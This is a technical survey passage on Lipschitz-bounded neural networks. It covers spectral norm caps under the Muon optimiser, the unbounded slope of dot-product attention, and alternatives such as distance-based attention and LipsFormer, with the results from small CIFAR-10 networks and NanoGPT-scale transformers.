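| Spectral normalisation | divides all so that the largest meets the target | 2, 1.91, 0.45 |
| Projection towards orthogonality | moves all to the target | 2, 2, 2 |
| Spectral hammer | sets only the largest to the target | 2, 2.1, 0.5 |
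| Spectral soft cap | lowers large values smoothly, small ones hardly at all | 2, 1.94, 0.50 |
| Spectral hard cap | cuts values above the target down to it | 2, 2, 0.5 |

The spectral hammer leaves a norm of 2.1 because it acts on one singular value at a time. That suits AdamW, whose updates tend to be dominated by a few directions, but Muon raises many singular values at once, faster than the hammer can reduce them.

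Hard capping doesn't need a full decomposition, only the operation that Muon already performs. For a single number x and a cap β,

min(x, β) = ½(β + x − |β − x|),

and |β − x| is β − x times its own sign. Orthogonalisation does to singular values what taking the sign does to numbers, so two orthogonalisations and a few matrix products cap every singular value in parallel. The method goes back to work that Franz Cesista and Jianlin Su published in 2025.

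The Newton–Schulz approximation has an error of fixed size. Near the end of training, when the learning rate approaches zero, that error can be larger than the steps and accumulate. The soft cap solves this by adjusting its strength to the learning rate. It maps each singular value x to y = x − αx³, then replaces y with y + αy³. After one Muon step, the largest possible singular value is k = σ(1 − λη) + η, where σ is the target. Newhouse and colleagues choose the smallest α that brings k back to σ by solving a quartic equation. With σ = 2, η = 0.2 and no weight decay, k is 2.2 and α is about 0.04, the value used for the table. They prove that a matrix whose spectral norm starts at or below the target then never exceeds it. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which every update lines up with the weights, so the norms can drift slightly below the target late in training.

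They also derive a gentler variant that decays only the part of each singular value above a threshold β. If each step removes a fraction λ of that excess, the spectral norm settles at or below β + η(1 − λ)/λ. This bound falls to β as the learning rate η goes to zero, so a tight final bound doesn't need strong decay throughout training.

### The sweep and the CIFAR-10 pair

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 three-layer ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, varying the optimiser, the constraint, its strength and the learning rate. Muon reached lower validation loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW on both tasks. The older methods, weight decay and spectral normalisation, worked better with Muon than with AdamW. With AdamW, only the spectral hammer gave a competitive trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound.

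In the CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon, spectral normalisation and the two caps came within one percentage point of plain weight decay's accuracy and gave smaller Lipschitz bounds. The other methods came within four points. Every method with a preset target kept the hidden layer's norm at or below it, except the hammer, which exceeded it during the 50 epochs of training.

The sweep shows the best run at each level of the bound, so it compares the methods after extensive tuning. The search also differed between the two optimisers. For spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10, for example, the targets ran from 2 to 8 with AdamW and from 4 to 10 with Muon. The two caps weren't tested with AdamW because their guarantee depends on Muon's bounded steps.

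Two networks from the CIFAR-10 experiments both classified about 45% of the test images correctly. The one trained with AdamW and weight decay of 0.1 had a Lipschitz bound of 7,618.8, while the one trained with Muon and a soft cap of 3 on each matrix had a bound of 15.2.

These bounds measure a vector's length by the root mean square of its coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and the output has 10, so multiplying the bounds by √(10/3072), or 0.057, gives the Euclidean ones, which are about 435 for the AdamW network and 0.87 for the capped one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, certifying a prediction at the usual radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 87 in the AdamW network and 0.17 in the capped one.

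Newhouse and colleagues tested both networks with adversarial attacks on 2,000 test images but did not certify their robustness. As the permitted perturbation grew, the capped network kept the higher accuracy. The average probability it gave to the correct class started lower than the AdamW network's but declined slowly, while the AdamW network's fell sharply. The networks differ in both optimiser and constraint, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The accuracy is also low even by the standards of 1-Lipschitz networks, the best of which reach 85% on CIFAR-10 with useful certificates.

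### Norm control at larger scale

Muon itself has scaled well to large language models, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 (Huang, 2026, *Muon as a Residual Connection*). Pethick and colleagues tested Scion, a related family of optimisers with norm-limited steps, on language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi, found in 2025 that weight decay was one of two changes Muon needed for large language models.

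The other change weakens the 1/λ limit by multiplying each update by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's larger dimension, to match AdamW's typical step size. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, b is then 12.8, so with λ = 0.1 the spectral norm may reach 128. A trillion-parameter model can therefore have a proven limit on each of these matrices and still not be smooth in any useful sense.

Moonshot's engineers kept Kimi K2 stable with MuonClip, their version of the optimiser, rather than relying on that limit. Attention layers compare words through the products of two vectors, a query and a key, and these products can grow until training breaks down. MuonClip finds the largest product in each batch and scales down the query and key matrices when that product passes a threshold. Like a gradient penalty, which controls slopes only at sampled points, this controls only the values that occur in training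 and gives no bound for other inputs.

Optimising directly on orthogonal matrices gives a much tighter limit. In September 2025 Jeremy Bernstein of Thinking Machines Lab described a version of Muon that does this. It takes the best step of a given spectral norm that keeps W orthogonal to first order, then orthogonalises the updated W. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, it was more accurate than AdamW but slower per step. LipNeXt scaled a different orthogonal optimiser to 2 billion parameters, but its accuracy on ImageNet is far below that of ordinary classifiers.

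It is also doubtful that the limit on the weights explains why Muon trains so well. *Ky Fan Norms and Beyond* (Kravatskiy, Kozyrev and colleagues, 2025) introduces optimisers based on other matrix norms. F-Muon mixes Muon's update with the gradient divided by its Frobenius norm, and S-Muon mixes the update with the signs of the gradient's entries.

| Task | Muon | F-Muon |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.01% | 94.02% |
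| NanoGPT, loss after 1,750 steps | 3.279 | 3.281 |
| GPT-2 Medium, loss after 5,960 steps | 2.9198 | 2.9215 |

Both parts of F-Muon's update have a spectral norm of at most 1, so the 1/λ limit still holds. The sign matrix in S-Muon can have a much larger norm, which loosens the limit but did not hurt accuracy, and S-Muon reached 94.03% on CIFAR-10. A third optimiser, Neon, changes W along only one direction per step. Its updates have a spectral norm of exactly 1, so weight decay gives it the same limit as Muon, but it trained poorly.

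Strict caps on the weights are harder to keep without losing accuracy in larger models. When Newhouse and colleagues moved from these small networks to a transformer with 145 million parameters, they had to raise the target norm to 16 to match the accuracy of an unconstrained model, and the resulting Lipschitz bound was 10²⁶⁴.

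## Attention and Lipschitz-bounded transformers, 2021 to 2026

Capping the norm of every weight matrix bounds the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, but not that of an ordinary transformer, because attention multiplies its inputs by one another. Since 2021, researchers have replaced or rescaled the parts of the transformer that have no finite Lipschitz constant. Small transformers built this way perform well, but a larger one matched an ordinary model's performance only when its Lipschitz bound was astronomically large.

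### How attention works

A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word). An attention layer combines information across tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by each of three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. Token i's score for token j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in a query. Softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. In practice, a layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

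### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant because each score is a product of two inputs, so its slope grows with the size of the inputs, as the slope of x² does. Softmax is not the cause, since its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1/2. For example, if two scores are equal, each has weight 1/2, and raising one by a small δ while lowering the other by δ changes each weight by only about δ/2.

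Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant unless one of its weight matrices is zero. The simplest case has tokens that are single numbers and weights that all equal 1. Take three tokens with values 0, s and −s. The first token's scores are all zero, so it averages the three values equally and outputs 0. Now change it from 0 to a small number t. Its scores become t², ts and −ts, the average shifts towards s, and the output is approximately

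t × (2s² + 1)/3.

The slope is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. At s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output from 0 to about 57.5. The term 2s²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. Kim and colleagues' proof generalises this: a token at zero attends equally to all the others, and the slope of its output contains their variance, which has no upper limit. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys does not bound the slope.

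Such steep points are rare. If the first token were 1 instead of 0, with s = 100, its score for the token at 100 would be far above the other two. Softmax would then give that token practically all the weight, and small changes to the first token would have almost no effect. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that if one scales up almost any set of n tokens, the slope eventually stops growing and stays at or below about √n times the norm of the value matrix. The exceptions are sets where two tokens tie for a token's highest score.

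### Bounded inputs

On any bounded set of inputs, attention does have a Lipschitz constant. For n tokens whose vectors have length at most R, Castin and colleagues proved that one head satisfies

L ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where V is the value matrix, A is the product of the key and query matrices divided by √d, and the double bars mean the spectral norm. For large R the bound grows like R²√n. If both norms are 1, it is about 39 for 100 tokens at R = 1 and about 3,470 at R = 10.

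The factor √n can occur when all n tokens give nearly all their attention to the same token. Moving that token by a distance r then moves every output by about r, so the n changes together have a Euclidean length of about √n r.

Castin and colleagues measured the slopes of single attention layers in BERT and GPT-2 on passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In a pretrained BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the slope grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of tokens, n. On inputs the researchers constructed to be difficult, it grew at the worst-case rate of √n. In a pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors were larger in longer passages.

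They also give a bound that doesn't depend on the sequence length n, but it contains the factor e^(2‖A‖R²). With norms of 1 and R = 3, the bound is about 1.8 billion, and they show that it cannot be improved much. Dividing an attention layer's output by this bound would make the layer 1-Lipschitz at every length, but would reduce its output on ordinary passages almost to zero. For image transformers, where n is fixed, they consider dividing by the √n bound promising.

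A bound can also depend on the attention weights at a particular input. Luo and colleagues describe a 2025 bound by Yudin and colleagues that multiplies the R² term by the slope of softmax at those weights. That slope is at most 1/2 and falls to zero when all of a token's attention goes to one token, so the bound is small except when the largest weights are nearly equal.

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that these bounds hold only for bounded inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) considers this a minor limitation, since a model has a finite set of possible inputs. Kim and colleagues had already pointed out that a constant can exist and still be large, and that the region containing each layer's inputs depends on the weights of earlier layers. Their objection is decisive for certificates, because the certified radius depends on the size of the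 constant.

### Layer normalisation and residual sums

Most transformers keep the inputs to attention bounded by applying layer normalisation to every token vector. But layer normalisation itself magnifies differences between vectors whose coordinates are nearly equal. With two coordinates, it sends (0.001, 0) to (1, −1) and (0, 0.001) to (−1, 1). The inputs are 0.0014 apart and the outputs 2.83 apart, a factor of 2,000, and the factor grows without limit as the 0.001 shrinks towards zero.

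Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) state in *LipsFormer* that layer normalisation is not Lipschitz, while Kim and colleagues state that it is. The small number ε that software adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero can reconcile the two claims. With ε, the slope before any learned rescaling is at most 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common value 10⁻⁵. Twenty-four such layers can still contribute a factor of 10⁶⁰ to a product bound.

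Residual sums cause milder growth, since each can double the distance between two inputs even if the layer inside it has Lipschitz constant 1. A 12-layer transformer has 24 of these sums, one for each attention layer and one for each feed-forward layer (a two-matrix network applied to every token separately). If all these layers have constant 1, the product bound is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

### Attention by distance

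Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a distance. The weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(−‖query of i − key of j‖² / √d),

so a token attends mostly to tokens near it. Distant tokens can no longer make the slope large, because their weight shrinks much faster than their squared distance grows. These are the slopes of the first token's output in the example with tokens 0, s and −s:

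| s | Dot-product attention | Distance-based attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 67 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 1.00 |

For distance-based attention the slope in this example never exceeds about 1.65, whatever s is.

The guarantee requires the query and key matrices to be the same. Each token's query is then at distance zero from its own key, so the token always keeps a substantial weight on itself compared with any distant token. With different matrices, a token's query can be far from its own key and equally close to the keys of two tokens that are far apart. The slope then again grows with the distance between those two tokens.

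The constant still depends on the number of tokens. Each distant token has a tiny weight, but n of them together matter until their squared distance exceeds roughly log n. When changes are measured by the largest change in any coordinate, Kim and colleagues' bound grows like log n. With all norms equal to 1 and d = 1, it is about 19 for 1,000 tokens and 43 for a million. Using Euclidean distance adds a factor of √n, which raises the bound for 1,000 tokens to about 590.

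The experiments tested the idea on language models that predict the next character in newspaper text, using a fixed learning rate. The models in the last column also divide each attention layer by its Lipschitz bound, with changes measured by their largest coordinate. The numbers are test losses, so lower is better.

| Layers | Dot product | Distance-based | Distance-based, divided by its bound |
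|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 16 | failed to train | 1.027 | 1.029 |

Distance-based attention lost little accuracy and trained more stably. Dividing by the bound made shallow models clearly worse, though adding layers made up most of the difference. These experiments bounded only the attention layers, so they do not show how much bounding the whole transformer would have reduced performance.

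### LipsFormer

Qi and colleagues wanted stable training rather than certificates. Their image classifier, LipsFormer, changes four parts of the transformer:

| Part | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | divides by a spread that can be near zero | CenterNorm, which only subtracts the mean and applies a learned scale and shift |
| Dot-product attention | scores grow with the inputs | cosine attention, which first rescales every query, key and value to a length of about 1 |
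| Residual sum x + f(x) | constant up to 1 + Lip(f) | x + αf(x), with a small learned α |
| Initial weights | spectral norms vary | division by the spectral norm, once, before training |

If each of M residual connections scales its block by α = 1/M, and each block has a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, the product of the connections' Lipschitz constants is at most (1 + κ/M)^M, which is below e^κ at any depth. For κ = 1, the bound is below 2.72, compared with 2^M without the scaling.

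A small LipsFormer, trained on ImageNet without the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate starts low and rises gradually, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, against 82.7% for CSwin, the transformer it is based on. In shorter runs, each with one part of the design changed, the network did not converge with layer normalisation, and training diverged with dot-product attention or an initial α of 0.4. Cosine attention reached 81.6% and Kim and colleagues' distance-based attention 81.3%.

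The bound holds only at the start of training, because α, the scales in CenterNorm and the weight matrices can all grow afterwards. Qi and colleagues did not keep the scales within a fixed range in the main experiments, though they say this is possible. Their α was also larger than the theorem assumes. With α = 0.2, 25 residual connections can multiply distances by 1.2²⁵, or about 95, even if every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

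Cosine attention has the same weakness as layer normalisation, because rescaling a very short vector to length 1 magnifies any change in it. Qi and colleagues add an ε to prevent this, and their bound on the attention layer contains the factor 1/√ε. According to Newhouse and colleagues, the published code sets ε to zero, which may leave the layer with no finite bound.

### Averages instead of sums, and division by d

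In 2024 Tim Large and colleagues proposed two other changes, which Newhouse and colleagues adopted. The first replaces the residual sum with a weighted average, which, as in Parseval networks, is 1-Lipschitz whenever f is. For a transformer with 24 residual connections it is

(23/24) x + (1/24) f(x).

The second change divides the attention scores by d instead of √d. The usual √d suits random vectors, because the dot product of two independent vectors whose coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1 is typically about √d in size. But if the two vectors point the same way, their dot product is about d, and a Lipschitz bound must hold in the worst case. When every query, key and value has a root mean square (RMS) of at most 1, dividing by d keeps all scores between −1 and 1. Large and colleagues proved that attention is then 1-Lipschitz as a function of its queries, keys and values.

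The proof measures the size of a change by taking the RMS of each token's vector, then the largest value over the tokens. A weighted average cannot increase this measure, however many tokens there are, so the factor of √n disappears. Converting the result to Euclidean distance over the whole sequence can bring back a factor of up to √n.

Scores between −1 and 1 also limit how sharply attention can focus. No token's weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another's, so among 1,000 tokens the largest possible weight is about 0.7%. A head cannot copy information from one particular token at this setting, and Newhouse and colleagues had to tune the scale of the attention scores, among other settings.

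### Calculating a bound for a whole transformer

Newhouse and colleagues removed layer normalisation and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step, using the methods from the previous section. The activations can then have an RMS above 1, so computing the network's Lipschitz bound takes two passes through it. All norms here are spectral norms rescaled to match RMS lengths.

1. Limit the activations. The token vectors enter with an RMS of at most a = 1. A feed-forward layer can enlarge them by at most the product of its two weight norms, divided by 1.1289 because the network uses GELU scaled down by that number. Attention can enlarge them by at most the product of its value and output norms, and the network multiplies its output by 1/3. Averaging with the residual connection gives the limit a for the next layer.
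2. Limit the slope of each block and compose them. If the constant up to some layer is L and the next block has the constant B, the constant afterwards is at most (23/24)L + (1/24)LB.

For attention, B follows from a short argument. The output can change because the values change or because the weights change. The first effect is never larger than the change in the values. The second is at most the size of the values times the change in the weights, which is at most the change in the queries times the size of the keys plus the reverse. If every weight norm is σ, this gives

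B = σ² × max(1, σ²a²).

The factor 1/3 on the output compensates for each token feeding the queries, keys and values at once. With σ = 1 and a = 1, B is 1 and the stack of layers is 1-Lipschitz. B rises to 16 with σ = 2 and to 65,536 with σ = 16.

For the feed-forward layer, Newhouse and colleagues divide the Lipschitz constant by 1.1289, although the scaled GELU already has a constant of 1. The correct constant for the layer is therefore 1.1289 times theirs. Over twelve layers, this correction raises the final bound by a factor of at most 4.3.

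The bound becomes very large because the activation limit grows with each layer. At σ = 16, the limit rises from 1 to about 47 after one attention layer and one feed-forward layer. B depends on the square of this limit, so the second attention layer has a constant of about 145 million, and the constant grows by a factor of 2,200 with each further layer. The exponent of the final bound therefore grows with the square of the depth. For twelve layers with every norm at 16, this calculation gives about 10²⁷⁵, close in exponent to the 10²⁶⁴ that Newhouse and colleagues report for such a model.

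### Results on Shakespeare and on web text

Newhouse and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 on Shakespeare's text, and it predicted the next character correctly 60% of the time. Its validation loss was 1.29, against 1.47 for a published baseline that was twice as deep and trained for 5,000 steps instead of 2,000. They warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned and that part of the gain may come from using Muon instead of AdamW as the optimiser. Their best model reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6. To get these losses, they had to train later layers more than earlier ones, halving the learning rate for each residual layer further from the output, and they do not know why.

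The larger test was the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small GPT-2-style language model on web text as quickly as possible. The baseline was the contest's highly tuned record model. The table shows next-token accuracy on unseen text for the 145-million-parameter models. "Largest activation" is the largest number inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
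|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Lipschitz parts, no cap on the weights | none | 0.7 billion | diverged | diverged | – |
| LipsFormer design | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Norms held at 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |
| Norms capped at 8 (soft cap) | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Norms held at 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |

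The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than its accuracy suggests. A loss of 5.047 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 156 tokens, and a loss of 3.280 to guessing among about 27. Most of the model's constant of 10 comes from the last step, which multiplies the final scores by 8. Spectral normalisation controlled the norms in this model with two rounds of power iteration per step, but they still exceeded the target by about 10%, so a sound bound has to use accurately measured norms instead of the target.

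Matching the baseline required four times as many training tokens as well as the enormous bound. The LipsFormer figure is probably too low. Newhouse and colleagues put 128, the size of an attention head, into a formula where Qi and colleagues use the number of tokens, and language models usually process far more than 128 tokens at once.

### What a bound of 10²⁶⁴ means

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a certificate. To guarantee that the scores change by less than 1, the input vectors would have to differ by less than 10⁻²⁶⁴, but the smallest positive value that the commonly used 32-bit numbers can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The guarantee therefore covers no two different inputs stored in that format. Even the bound of 10 guarantees little for text, because swapping one token for another can move its vector by up to 2 in RMS, which would allow the scores to move by 20.

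The bound may still be very loose for a well-behaved network. In the model with norms of 16, the first pass of the calculation allows activations of about 10²⁰, while the largest observed was 160. That gap explains much of the exponent, but norms of 16 would still give a bound of about 10⁵⁴ if the activations never exceeded an RMS of 1. The rest of the slack would have to come from the causes that loosen every product bound, such as layers whose most amplified directions do not line up.

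The evidence that weight caps help is mostly about training. The capped model trained without layer normalisation or the other usual stabilisers, while the same model without caps diverged. The capped model's small activations are weaker evidence, because LipsFormer also kept activations small without capping its weights, and a network with small activations can still change abruptly between nearby inputs, as attention does near a tie between scores. Newhouse and colleagues did not measure how sharply their large models' outputs change with their inputs on real text. That measurement would show whether the caps made the network smoother or only kept its activations small.

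They suggest that a different architecture or a way to avoid a global bound may be needed, because the bound grows so quickly with depth whenever the norms exceed 1.

### Newer architectures

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) introduces a transformer that is provably 1-Lipschitz in the query (the token being updated) when the other tokens (the context) stay fixed, however long the context is. The network also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, but that constant is not guaranteed to be at most 1. Changing the wording of a language model's input changes the context too, so the bound of 1 is only part of what a certificate for text would need.

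Another option is to replace attention with a state-space model, which passes a running summary from one token to the next instead of comparing every pair. *LipSSM* (2026) describes one whose layers together satisfy a Lipschitz bound fixed in advance. To check the proof of this bound, its developers searched over both inputs and weights for the steepest slope they could find, then computed that slope exactly. With the bound set to 1, the slope stayed below 1 in every configuration they tried, which is consistent with the proof but would not establish the bound on its own.
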